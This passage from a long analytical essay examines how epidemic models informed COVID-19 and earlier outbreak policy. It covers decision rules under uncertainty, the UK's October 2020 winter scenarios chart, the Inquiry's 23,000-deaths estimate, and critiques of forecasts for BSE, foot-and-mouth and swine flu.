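Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, tried the process on the reopening of workplaces in a typical US county of 100,000 people. Sixteen groups contributed 17 models. In the first round, the groups disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed under a policy of keeping them closed throughout. Some had counted from the start of the projection, which gave 184 days, and others from the earlier stay-at-home order or state of emergency, which gave up to 244. The discussion removed this disagreement. It also led the organisers to change a policy of reopening workplaces once cases fell to 1% of their peak. In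 several models cases never fell that far, so the organisers raised the threshold to 5%.

The final projections still varied widely in size, but the models generally agreed on the ranking:

| Policy | Median reduction in infections compared with reopening at once | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
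| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |

Shea and colleagues had not expected the models to agree so closely on the ranking. As with Report 9's packages, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each policy is roughly a stricter version of the one ranked below it. The ranking also doesn't settle the choice, since ranking the policies by days closed reverses it. The combined probabilities were more useful. Staying closed and reopening two weeks after the peak had similar median peaks in hospital demand, but the chance of exceeding the county's 200 beds was 11% for staying closed and 34% for reopening.

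The researchers also compared their projections with 84 real counties that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. The median county had 48 deaths. The median projection was 73, and the middle half of the projected range ran from 12 to 228. This is decent agreement for a six-month projection, but the comparison tests only the policy of staying closed. The process was also slow, with second-round results due on 12 July for projections that started from 15 May. It became faster with practice, and the Scenario Modeling Hub, which grew partly out of this work, later produced emergency rounds on Omicron just over two weeks apart.

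### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Giving every model equal weight assumes that each is equally likely to be right, and a minister may have no good reason for that weighting or any other. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, recommends first discarding any policy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Several policies usually remain, and there is no single correct rule for choosing among them.

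Suppose a government must decide now whether to impose restrictions. If it acts, the total loss is 60 whether the epidemic is mild or severe. If it waits, the loss is 0 in a mild epidemic and 100 in a severe one.

| | Loss if mild | Loss if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

A minister who wants to minimise the worst loss acts, because the worst loss is 60 from acting and 100 from waiting. Economists call this rule maximin because it maximises the minimum welfare. Regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. A minister who wants to minimise the largest regret waits, because the largest regret is 40 from waiting and 60 from acting. A minister who wants to minimise the expected loss acts only if a severe epidemic is more than 60% likely.

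The first two rules don't use probabilities, but here minimising the worst loss leads to the same choice as being certain that the epidemic will be severe, and minimising the largest regret leads to the same choice as giving a severe epidemic a 50% chance. A minister who finds either probability implausible should be wary of the corresponding rule.

In March 2020, Ioannidis objected that "prepare-for-the-worst reasoning leads to extreme measures" that nobody knew to be effective. Barnett (2020) replies that, according to economic theory, greater uncertainty should make policymakers more anxious to avoid large losses. This supports restrictions only if waiting has the worst possible outcome. If restrictions might cause a long recession with even larger losses, the same reasoning favours waiting. Barnett's reply therefore doesn't fully answer Ioannidis, who was uncertain about the restrictions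 as well as the virus.

*Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice of decision rule can greatly change the policy even when everyone accepts the same models. It compares three models of school closures. If children spread the virus as they spread influenza, the best closure lasts 20 weeks. If children hardly spread it, schools should stay open. If closures help mainly at the beginning, the best length is 10 weeks. A government that gives the three models equal weight and minimises expected loss closes schools for 10 weeks, while one that plans for the worst model closes them for 20. Two intermediate rules, which give extra weight to bad outcomes without considering only the worst, lead to closures of 12 and 13 weeks.

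The 20-week figure also depends on how the government measures the outcome. If the government counts the whole damage of the epidemic, the worst case is the influenza-like model. If it counts only the net benefit of closing schools, the worst case is the model in which closing them achieves nothing, and the same rule leads the government to keep them open. Regret avoids this problem because it compares policies within each model.

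Manski favours minimising regret and suggests that different places try different policies. In the loss table, if 40% of regions act and the rest wait, the average loss is 24 in a mild epidemic and 84 in a severe one. The largest regret is 24, compared with 40 if every region waits. The government can also see which regions do better and move the others towards the more successful policy.

This works less well for epidemics than for most policies because infected people travel, so a region that waits can undo the efforts of one that acts. Manski also acknowledges that American states did not choose their policies at random. A state that locked down because its hospitals were filling up is a poor comparison for one that stayed open because it had few cases.

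### Adaptive plans with stated triggers

A government can also wait but commit to acting if hospital admissions pass a stated level. Suppose that the loss from acting late in a severe epidemic is 75, made up of the original 60 plus 15 for infections during the delay. This plan loses nothing in a mild epidemic, and its largest regret is 15. With this option available, acting immediately minimises the expected loss only if the probability of a severe epidemic is above 80%, rather than 60%. A minister who cares only about the worst loss would still act immediately.

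The trigger must allow for delays. If infections double every five days and patients reach hospital ten days after infection, daily admissions will roughly quadruple after the restrictions begin. A region that can cope with 400 admissions a day therefore needs a trigger of about 100.

Robust decision making is a method for finding a plan when people can't agree on the right model or the probabilities. Analysts simulate each plan under many possible futures and measure its regret in each one, meaning how far it falls short of the best plan for that future. They then identify the conditions under which the plan does badly and revise it. A robust plan does reasonably well in most of the futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. The RAND dissertation *Robust Decision Making in Health Policy* reports that adaptive reopening plans did better than non-adaptive ones.

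*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to 78 plans for lifting restrictions as vaccines arrived. Each plan sets restrictions on a scale from 1 to 6, according to how many people are infected. A number called the level of caution determines how sharply restrictions respond. At a level of 5, close to California's actual rule, the strictest measures apply once 0.1% of the population is infected, compared with 1% at a level of 0.5.

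The researchers found that keeping the level of caution fixed could lead to both more deaths and more days of restrictions. Their baseline plan, fixed at level 6, had a regret of 12 deaths per 100,000 people and 238 days of restrictions. A plan that began at 24 and fell to a tenth of that on 4 July 2021 had a regret of 9 deaths and 213 days. These figures summarise many futures, so the second plan may not be better in every one. It also relaxes on a date chosen months in advance. The highly transmissible Delta variant was spreading in the United States by that July, just as the plan would have cut caution to a tenth of its earlier level.

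A government using this method doesn't need one probability for each future, but the analysts still choose which futures to simulate. If they leave out a variant that escapes immunity, a plan can look robust because nobody tested it against one.

### How much weight to give extreme outcomes

A list of plausible futures is most likely to mislead when the rare ones do most of the damage. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argue in *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020) that this is true of epidemics. They studied 72 major epidemics and found that the death tolls were fat-tailed, with extreme tolls much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

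Suppose that out of 1,000 outbreaks, 900 kill 1,000 people each, 90 kill 100,000 each and 10 kill 10 million each. The average death toll is about 110,000, and the ten largest outbreaks account for 91% of all deaths. Someone who studied a random sample of 50 outbreaks would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and would then probably estimate an average of around 10,000. More data of the same kind would improve this estimate only slowly.

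Cirillo and Taleb conclude that policymakers should not base precautions on an average or a single forecast. They recommend extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest events. Dutch engineers use it to decide how high to build dykes, since a dyke has to withstand the highest sea level, not the average one. On this view, early precaution is attractive because its burden is small compared with that of the worst outcomes, and because the epidemic may be out of control by the time there is enough data to settle the question.

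In a discussion of the dispute on Andrew Gelman's blog, *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) agrees with Taleb that the distribution matters more than the point forecast, but says that forecasting a distribution is very hard. The criticism of point forecasts applies more to headlines than to the models, many of which were published with ranges. But those ranges were often too narrow, which supports the concern about extremes.

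Ioannidis and colleagues reply that the 72 epidemics are a badly biased sample, because historians record the outbreaks that killed the most people. They suggest that tens of millions of outbreaks must have killed only a couple of people each, and that thousands may have killed more than 1,000, mostly without leaving a record. In the example above, if historians recorded all ten of the largest outbreaks, half of the middle group and none of the smallest, then ten of the 55 recorded outbreaks, or 18%, would have killed ten million people each, although the true share is 1%.

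The objection is strong against using the 72 epidemics to estimate how often a new outbreak becomes a catastrophe. It is weaker against the claim that the tail is fat, because missing the small outbreaks does not change how the large ones compare with each other. Missing many middle-sized ones would, and Ioannidis and colleagues think that happened too. But by March 2020 COVID-19 had already spread between continents and filled hospitals in northern Italy, so the millions of outbreaks in history that died out in a village were a poor guide for ministers.

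The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accept that "immediate better-safe-than-sorry responses are legitimate" until scientists know how widespread and how lethal a new virus is. They want governments to drop extreme forecasts once good evidence contradicts them, and they fear that better detection of outbreaks will lead to repeated false alarms. The Dutch comparison doesn't resolve this concern, because an unnecessary lockdown does serious harm every time, whereas a dyke that is a metre too high wastes some money. A fat tail is therefore a much better argument for cheap early measures, such as testing and tracing the first cases, than for months of closed schools.

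### How strong the evidence must be for coercion

The decision rules give the harms of restrictions no special weight, but many people think a government needs especially good evidence before it confines its citizens. In *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (2020), the philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argue that governments bear the burden of justifying such severe limits on liberty. They accept that lockdowns can be justified in principle but conclude that governments had not met this burden when they imposed or continued them.

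Suppose a government may restrict people only if it is 90% sure that the epidemic will be severe, and the actual probability is 80%. The government must then wait, which in the loss table has an expected loss of 80, compared with 60 for acting. A defender of the 90% standard might say that the 60 leaves out the value of liberty. If including it raises the loss from acting to 90, minimising the expected loss gives the same 90% threshold. But if the 60 already includes liberty, the defender needs another argument, perhaps that harm the state inflicts is worse than harm it fails to prevent.

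Criminal trials use such a high standard, but a court can usually take months to examine the evidence without making the crime worse. In an epidemic, infections multiply while a government waits for better evidence, and people who never agreed to the risk catch the virus from others.

In *Were Lockdowns Justified?* (2021), Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White argue that Winsberg and his co-authors did not adequately support their factual claims that knowledge of the virus was too poor, that epidemiologists' estimates were biased, that evidence for lockdowns was insufficient and that lockdowns did more harm than good. They conclude only that whether lockdowns were justified remains an open question.

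An open question counts against a lockdown if the government bears the whole burden of proof, but not if it must also justify leaving people exposed to a dangerous infection. Requiring both justifications seems more reasonable in the first weeks of an epidemic, when waiting can be as irreversible as acting. The case for putting the whole burden on the government grows with time, because a government that has had two months to run antibody surveys can no longer blame weak evidence on urgency. It could, for example, let each lockdown order expire after four weeks unless it publishes new evidence for renewing it.

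## How projections are presented to governments and the public

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced at a televised press conference England's second national lockdown, which began on 5 November. His chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, showed a chart of possible daily deaths in England over the winter, with four curves from four modelling groups. One curve passed 4,000 deaths a day. The highest daily toll of the first wave had been 1,073, according to ITV News' *Covid* (2020).

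### The chart of 31 October 2020

In the UK government's published slides, the chart is titled "Winter scenarios from early working analysis", and its stated condition is "no changes in policy or behaviour". A line in capitals adds that these are scenarios, not predictions or forecasts. The modellers had produced the curves in the week of 9 October, about three weeks earlier, so the curves could already be compared with actual deaths.

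Howdon and Heneghan (2020) made this comparison in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, two days after the press conference. They did not have the raw data, so they used software to estimate the values for 1 November from the chart. Actual deaths were then averaging just over 200 a day.

| Modelling group | Deaths on 1 November | Multiple of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 | 5.0 |
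| Imperial College | 486 | 2.4 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 | 1.3 |
| Warwick | 234 | 1.2 |

The chart's condition no longer held by then, because England had introduced three tiers of local restrictions on 14 October. These restrictions could make the winter peak much lower than projected, but they explain little of the gap on 1 November. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so most people who died around that date had caught the virus before the tiers could protect them.

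Pessimistic assumptions explain some of the gap. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, Neil Ferguson wrote that the groups had assumed an R of 1.3 to 1.5 and a minimal effect from the tiers. On 21 October the government's modelling committee, SPI-M-O, put R at 1.2 to 1.4. If infections pass from one person to the next every five days, an R of 1.5 produces about two and a half times as many new infections after three weeks as an R of 1.2. The excess in deaths would be smaller because deaths come later. The highest curve was five times too high, and other groups working from the same assumptions came much closer, so most of its error probably came from the model or its inputs rather than the scenario.

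Cambridge's own weekly projections had also fallen. On 12 October its modellers projected 588 deaths for 30 October. On 21 October they projected 324 for 31 October, and on 28 October, 241 for 5 November. The chart's curve was deliberately pessimistic and these were best estimates, so a gap was to be expected, but hardly a factor of four within days. *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*, a BBC report, adds that Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, had reportedly used the chart in the meetings where the government decided on the lockdown. If so, the old curve may have influenced the decision as well as its presentation.

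The chart also gave the least accurate curve the most prominence. Andrew Griffith, a Conservative MP, pointed out to Vallance that its peak was almost double the next highest, while the other three peaks were within about 20% of one another. Vallance agreed that it was an outlier and said this was why his advisory group, SAGE, preferred combined projections to those of individual groups. Showing the curves separately revealed that the modellers disagreed, but viewers had no way of knowing that recent deaths already fitted the lower curves better.

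### The government's defence and the corrected slides

Vallance and Whitty answered questions from MPs on 3 November, the day before Parliament voted on the lockdown. The transcript is in the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Vallance said he had presented the curves as scenarios and regretted it if that had not come across. He asked MPs to concentrate on SPI-M-O's six-week projections, which had closely matched actual numbers over the previous month. Under those projections, daily deaths in mid-December might equal the first-wave peak if nothing changed.

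The strongest part of the defence was Whitty's statement that much of his advice did not depend on long-range modelling. England had 536 COVID-19 patients in hospital on 7 September, over 2,500 at the beginning of October and more than 10,000 on the day he spoke. Ferguson said hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days. Two more doublings at that pace would take daily deaths from about 250 to 1,000 by early December.

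Whitty argued that even 1,000 deaths a day would put hospitals under severe pressure. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, replied that the health service had coped with such a peak in the spring, so the difference between 1,000 and 4,000 was "quite material". It was material for a minister who would accept another peak like the spring's but not the collapse of hospitals, and who therefore needed to know whether 4,000 was credible. The hospital figures were enough, without the chart, for a minister who would lock down to avoid another such peak.

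On 3 November the government reissued two slides of the six-week projections because the ranges were plotted wrongly. The Inverness Courier's *Government criticised after errors emerge in key Covid-19 projections* reported that the upper end for daily admissions on 8 December fell from nearly 9,000 to just over 6,000, while the central figure stayed at just over 4,000. The upper end for deaths fell from about 1,500 a day to about 1,000. Downing Street said that there was no error in the underlying analysis and that hospitals would still exceed their first-wave peak without action. The unchanged central figures support this.

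Even the corrected ranges were easy to misread, because they were interquartile ranges, which contain only the middle half of the results. If the ranges were well calibrated, the actual figure would still have a one-in-four chance of being above the upper end. ITV News called the upper figures "top-end projections", which many readers would take to mean the highest plausible number.

Clark also asked whether the six-week projections included the effect of the tiers. Vallance replied that they did, as far as it had appeared in the data. But SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) had explained on 21 October that such projections could not reflect changes in transmission too recent to show in the hospital and death figures. The tiers were only two weeks old when SPI-M-O made the projections on 28 October, so the projections probably left out most of the tiers' effect. Whitty accepted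 that the tiers would make hospitals fill up later, but he saw no reliable sign that they had brought R below 1.

On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the way governments across the UK had released their data. Its head, Humpherson (2020), wrote to Vallance that this had "potential to confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics". The office's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* reports that the government published the sources for the press conference slides three days late and had not shared the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case that Johnson mentioned.

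Vallance answered the next day in *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19* (2020), saying that SAGE had published over 400 items and that his office did not own all the data, which sometimes caused delays. This fairly answers a general charge of secrecy, but it did not help MPs who had to vote on 4 November. Griffith had asked whether the models' assumptions would be public before the vote, and Vallance could say only that he hoped so. The former prime minister Theresa May told the Commons that to many people "it looks as if the figures are chosen to support the policy".

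### How a reasonable worst case gets read as a forecast

The four curves were preliminary work towards a new reasonable worst case. England needed a new one because infections, hospital admissions and deaths were already above the old one, as SPI-M-O reported on 21 October. The old scenario had assumed that the government would act decisively in mid-September to stop the growth in transmission, but the government had not done so. Outcomes can therefore exceed a reasonable worst case if its assumptions are too optimistic.

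People can misread the term "reasonable worst case" as the highest possible outcome, because of "worst case", or as the expected one, because of "reasonable". Because the figure is for planning, modellers choose pessimistic inputs and usually give no probability. When a minister then shows the figure while announcing a lockdown, it looks like a forecast of what will happen if the government does nothing. Viewers have to guess how probable that outcome is, and they may reasonably guess that it is likely, since a government would be unlikely to impose a lockdown over something improbable.

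Whitty told MPs that people tend to misread extreme projections as "This is what is going to happen", when their purpose is to prompt action that prevents it. A disclaimer on the slide is weak protection against this misreading. Whitty still favoured publishing as much as possible. The worst-case projection at the time had already reached the public through a leak, which is probably the worst way to release one, because readers get the number without its conditions.

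Officials can also encourage the public to treat scenarios as forecasts by citing a scenario's accuracy when it comes true and its conditions when it does not. In September 2020 Vallance presented a scenario in which infections kept doubling, leading to about 50,000 cases a day and then perhaps 200 deaths a day. He later reminded the committee that this was "a scenario, not a prediction", then added that the actual numbers had turned out very close to it.

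SPI-M-O had a better format available. Its statement of 21 October plots the six-week projection beside an optimistic scenario in which strict measures reduce R to 0.6 from 26 October, and says the real numbers were highly likely to fall between the two. This shows readers how much depends on policy and also gives them the modellers' judgement of what is likely, which the winter chart lacked.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

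Reports written after an epidemic can also state projections with more certainty than the original studies did. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its finding that an earlier lockdown would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. The number comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), which fitted a compartmental model to deaths, hospital records, test results and antibody surveys from England's seven health service regions. In the model, the transmission rate follows straight lines whose slopes change on the dates of policy changes, including the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March. To estimate the effect of different timing, the researchers changed the dates and reran the fitted model.

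Locking down a week earlier would have reduced estimated deaths up to 1 July 2020 from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% interval of 15,900 to 38,400. If the 48,600 is treated as exact, the reduction is 23,000, with a 95% interval of about 10,000 to 33,000. Locking down a week later would have increased estimated deaths to 132,800. The later lockdown changes the estimate more than the earlier one because infections were growing exponentially, so each further week of delay added more infections than the one before.

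The interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. An earlier version from December 2020, *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, estimated that deaths would have fallen from 36,700 to 15,700. The number of lives saved was similar, at 21,000, but this was 57% of the toll instead of 47%. The later model also underestimated deaths in care homes in some regions, and care homes accounted for an estimated 28% of all COVID-19 deaths by August. The model also seems to assume that people would have complied with an order on 16 March as fully as they did a week later, when the danger was more obvious.

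The wording became firmer as others repeated the estimate. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths. The Inquiry kept "could have" in its main report and called the figure an estimate, but its executive summary stated that "modelling has established" that deaths "would have been reduced". BBC News then reported in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths". The number stayed the same, but neither the executive summary's sentence nor the news report gave its range.

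The Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry on 19 February 2026 with the two objections described earlier. One was that certainty had been overstated, since an interval captures only part of a model's uncertainty and modellers also have to make assumptions that no interval reflects. The other was that the calculation had moved the voluntary measures a week earlier as well as the lockdown.

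The effect of an earlier lockdown depends on whether voluntary measures also start earlier. Suppose daily infections quadruple each week without any measures, double each week under voluntary measures and fall under a lockdown. If there are 1,000 on 9 March, there are 4,000 on 16 March, when the voluntary measures begin, and 8,000 on 23 March, when the lockdown begins. Moving only the lockdown to 16 March halves the peak to 4,000. Moving the voluntary measures to 9 March as well cuts it to 2,000, because this removes the week of quadrupling instead of the week of doubling.

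Connah replied for the Inquiry on the same day. He conceded the point about wording and said the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. He maintained that the conclusion about timing stood because it rested on all the evidence rather than one model. His defence seems reasonable for the broad claim that acting earlier would have saved thousands of lives, since even the least favourable end of the interval implies about 10,000 lives saved.

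The estimate stops at 1 July 2020, a further qualification that the regulator did not raise. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought forward its autumn measures. BBC News did tell readers that the Inquiry was not claiming a lower toll for the whole pandemic.

### Standards for publishing and using models

The most direct remedy is to publish a model's code, data and assumptions with its results. In his letter, Humpherson asked governments to publish the outputs, methods and key assumptions whenever they refer to a model in public, particularly to support a major decision. If the government had done so on 31 October, MPs could have seen the assumptions about R and the tiers before they voted, and Howdon and Heneghan would not have had to trace the curves from a picture. Someone might also have spotted the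 wrongly plotted ranges sooner. For the 23,000 figure, a specialist could have checked in the code which dates the modellers had moved. But few journalists or ministers can read an epidemic model's code, so the important assumptions also need to appear in plain words next to the result.

A checklist can prompt researchers to write them down. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, set out the EPIFORGE guidelines, a list of 19 items for papers that forecast epidemics. They chose the items by repeatedly asking 46 modellers and users of models to score them for importance. Several items bear on the British cases:

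- Researchers should state and justify any assumptions about current and future interventions. For the winter chart, this would have revealed the assumption that the tiers would do little.
- They should explain the uncertainty in non-technical language. This would have helped people understand that a quarter of outcomes might exceed the top of an interquartile range.
- They should give published results a time-stamped version number. This makes it easier to see when newer results have replaced older ones.

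Pollett and colleagues wrote the list for forecasts, but they say many of its items may also be useful for projections and scenarios. The item on interventions, if applied to Knock and colleagues' counterfactual, would have required them to state that the voluntary measures changed too. The guidelines cover what scientists report, but not what an official later puts on a slide. The winter chart misled people even though it already had a date, a condition and a disclaimer.

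The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the latest edition of the UK government's handbook for people who commission, produce or check analysis, deals more directly with reuse. It distinguishes verification, which checks that analysis meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. The wrongly plotted ranges failed verification. The winter scenarios might have passed, since the modellers had set out to calculate what would happen under pessimistic assumptions and had done so. But the scenarios failed validation when officials used them to explain a lockdown to the public.

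Under the handbook, analysts should record whether their work is valid only for a limited time or under certain conditions. They should also use version control so that they work from the latest version, and anyone who reuses old work may need to confirm that its assumptions still suit the new purpose. An official who followed this advice on 30 October would have found that England had new restrictions and that Cambridge had newer figures. Comparing the curves with the latest deaths would have taken a few minutes. The handbook also calls for a log of each assumption, its likely effect, and who made and approved it. A log for the 23,000 figure would have included the date of the voluntary measures.

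The government already had guidance on quality assurance when it showed the winter chart, since the earlier edition of the handbook dates from 2015. Such rules help only if somebody has the time and authority to stop a slide before a press conference. The handbook requires someone independent of the analysts to check their work. But it is guidance for government, and the Inquiry is independent, so the Inquiry's new checks will have to serve the same purpose.

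*Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a manifesto published in *Nature* in June 2020, is by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, who also developed the audit of models' hidden choices described earlier. It calls on modellers and users to pay attention to assumptions, the temptation to build overly complex models, the way interests and purposes frame results, the harm misplaced precision can do, and what nobody knows. For the winter chart, the point about framing raises the question of why officials used a pessimistic planning exercise in a public announcement when they had more reliable six-week projections. The warning about precision applies to the phrase "modelling has established". Officials could agree with all five principles and still show an out-of-date curve, and applying them would not have revealed the plotting error or the moved date, because the manifesto doesn't include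 a procedure.

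## The argument that pandemic forecasting keeps failing

Clearer slides and published code would help little if the projections themselves were usually wrong. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argue that they are in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, which first appeared online in June 2020 and then in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2022. They don't set out their case in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

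1. Epidemic projections have repeatedly missed by large factors.
2. The causes recur, and some of them cannot be fixed.
3. The errors lean towards alarm.
4. Governments should therefore give such projections little weight in costly decisions.

Ioannidis and colleagues mostly imply the claim about alarm. Nearly all their examples are overestimates, and they suspect that extreme forecasts get more publicity. The conclusion is also a little stronger than some of what they write. They think abandoning epidemic forecasting would be undesirable, though they write that "at best, epidemic models offer only tentative evidence." They accept extreme forecasts as possible scenarios in the first weeks of an outbreak, and mainly object to long lockdowns based on such forecasts.

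### Causes that can and cannot be fixed

Ioannidis and colleagues list 13 causes of failure and comment on how far each could be remedied. Their comments sort the causes into three groups:

| Prospects | Causes |
|---|---|
| Better practice can fix them | Inconsistent records of deaths; assuming that everyone mixes equally; ignoring age and existing illness; undisclosed methods; coding errors; too few runs of models that use random draws; counting only COVID-19 outcomes; teams without medical expertise |
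| Time and research can reduce them | Poor early estimates of R0 and the IFR; weak evidence on what interventions achieve |
| Hard or impossible to fix | High sensitivity to small errors; groupthink; selective reporting of extreme forecasts |

Two of the fixable faults, ignoring age and counting only COVID-19 outcomes, limit what a forecast is useful for but don't make it wrong.

Groupthink and selective reporting seem easier to address than the list suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues write that models are "very difficult, if not impossible, to pre-register", which lets modellers tune their results to prevailing opinion. But the US Forecast Hub's weekly submissions amounted to pre-registration, and the Hub kept dull forecasts as well as alarming ones, although teams could still influence one another.

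The argument is right that projections are sensitive to small errors, because exponential growth magnifies them however careful the modellers are. Early data are also poor, so the first long-range projections tend to be the least reliable, and governments receive them just as they are deciding whether to act.

### Mad cow disease

Forecasts made before 2020 are a useful test because they predate the dispute over lockdowns. Ioannidis and colleagues write that modellers expected up to 150,000 UK deaths from bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. People who ate infected beef could develop a human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), often more than a decade later. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK* (2025), a table from the national surveillance unit (NCJDRSU), lists 178 deaths from vCJD, the last in 2016.

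The figure of 150,000 comes from *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection*, by Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues (2002). They asked what would happen if BSE had also reached British sheep, and stated that they were not estimating the likelihood of this. For infection from cattle alone, their 95% interval for human deaths up to 2080 was 50 to 50,000. The upper end rose to 150,000 only if the disease was spreading both within and between flocks and an infected sheep was ten times as infectious as an infected cow.

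No survey has since found BSE in British sheep, so the fair comparison is with the intervals for cattle alone. The paper gives these for several periods:

| Period | Projected vCJD deaths (95% interval) | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 | 20–100 | 37 |
| 2001–2005 | 40–400 | 69 |
| 2001–2010 | 40–1,200 | 87 |
| 2001–2020 | 40–5,000 | 94 |

Every interval contained the actual death toll, so the forecasts passed the coverage test, although Ioannidis and colleagues count them as a failure. They weren't very useful, since a government learns little from a range of 50 to 50,000 deaths except that the toll is highly uncertain. The upper end was so high because the model fitted the known cases about equally well with any future toll below 10,000. The best-fitting tolls, generally between 100 and 1,000, would have been a better guide, and the actual toll was just below that range.

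The projection for sheep led to no drastic action at the time. The Food Standards Agency, which had commissioned the research, did not advise against eating lamb and reminded the public that the risk was theoretical, as Davies (2002) reported in *Food agency cools sheep BSE fears*.

Lists of failures leave out a forecast for the same disease that was close. Valleron, Boelle and colleagues (2001), in *Estimation of epidemic size and incubation time based on age characteristics*, forecast 205 cases in total, which was about 15% too high, with an upper limit of 403. They estimated how long the disease takes to appear from the youth of the patients, whose mean age was 28.

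A later model did much worse, despite having more data. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) projected a further wave, peaking at about 11 cases a year, in people whose genes had so far mostly protected them. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 forecast with a median of 390 future cases and a 95% range of 84 to 3,000. Only seven people have died of vCJD since the end of 2010. A late wave remains possible, but even 84 cases now looks very unlikely.

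Roberts and colleagues published their own projection in November 2025, which gives a 48% chance of no further cases and a mean of 2.7 cases. Checking it will take decades, because some people may carry the infection for 30 years or more before falling ill. But they also tested the method on past data by fitting the model to cases up to 2006. It predicted about 7 cases for 2007 to 2023 in the genetic group that accounts for nearly all patients. The actual number was 18, so a model of the same disease can also err on the low side.

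### A figure attached to the wrong disease

In the version of 11 June 2020, Ioannidis and colleagues wrote that the prediction for foot-and-mouth disease had "expected up to 150,000 deaths in the UK" and had led to the slaughter of millions of animals. Foot-and-mouth is a livestock disease that hardly ever infects people. They cited the 2002 paper on BSE in sheep.

A draft from later that month attributed the figure to BSE, and the accepted version keeps this correction. But it doesn't mention that the projection of 150,000 deaths depended on an epidemic in sheep that nobody had detected. It also cites the lower bound of 50 as if its closeness to the outcome counted against the model.

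A popular list of Neil Ferguson's supposed failures has a similar problem. The version quoted in *Why did anyone ever listen to this guy?*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, includes 150,000 deaths and 50,000 deaths as separate misses. Both appear to be upper bounds from the 2002 paper, the first for a scenario in which sheep were infected and the second for one in which they were not.

### Foot-and-mouth disease in 2001

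Foot-and-mouth belongs in the argument as a dispute about what would have happened under a different policy. According to *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, the virus infected 2,026 farms, and the authorities killed the livestock on another 8,570 as a precaution. Modellers had suggested killing the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48, a policy known as the contiguous cull. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Modeling disease spread* (2009) reports that nearly six million animals were killed. About two million of those were killed because farmers could not move or sell them, not to control the disease.

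The models' forecasts of the epidemic's size seem to have been fairly good. A minister told Parliament that the government's main simulation had been accurate about the final size (Hansard, 2002). *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* reports that a model of the type used in 2001 was only 5% to 15% accurate in predicting which farms would report infection. But two runs of the same model matched each other no better than that, so the low accuracy is mostly due to chance.

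The forecast of when the epidemic would end was too optimistic. Private Eye's *Not the foot and mouth* (2001) recounts that MPs saw a curve on 25 April that showed the epidemic ending by 7 June. The last case came on 30 September.

The serious dispute is over whether the contiguous cull was necessary. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues argue in *Destructive tension* that traditional methods had controlled the spread a week before the cull began. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006) object in *Use and abuse of mathematical models* that unvalidated models drove the policy. However, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009) found in simulations, reported in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, that culling neighbouring farms reduces the total number of farms left without livestock. Two of those researchers had worked on one of the 2001 models, and a simulation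 can't show whether models of its kind exaggerate the benefit of culling. If Mansley and colleagues are right about the timing, the government killed many healthy animals because it was wrong about what would have happened without the cull. That would support the argument of Ioannidis and colleagues much better than the misplaced death toll did.

### Swine flu and Ebola

The UK government's swine flu projection of July 2009 clearly failed. It gave a range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died. The upper figure was a reasonable worst case and should not be judged as a prediction, but even the lower figure was nearly seven times the actual number of deaths.

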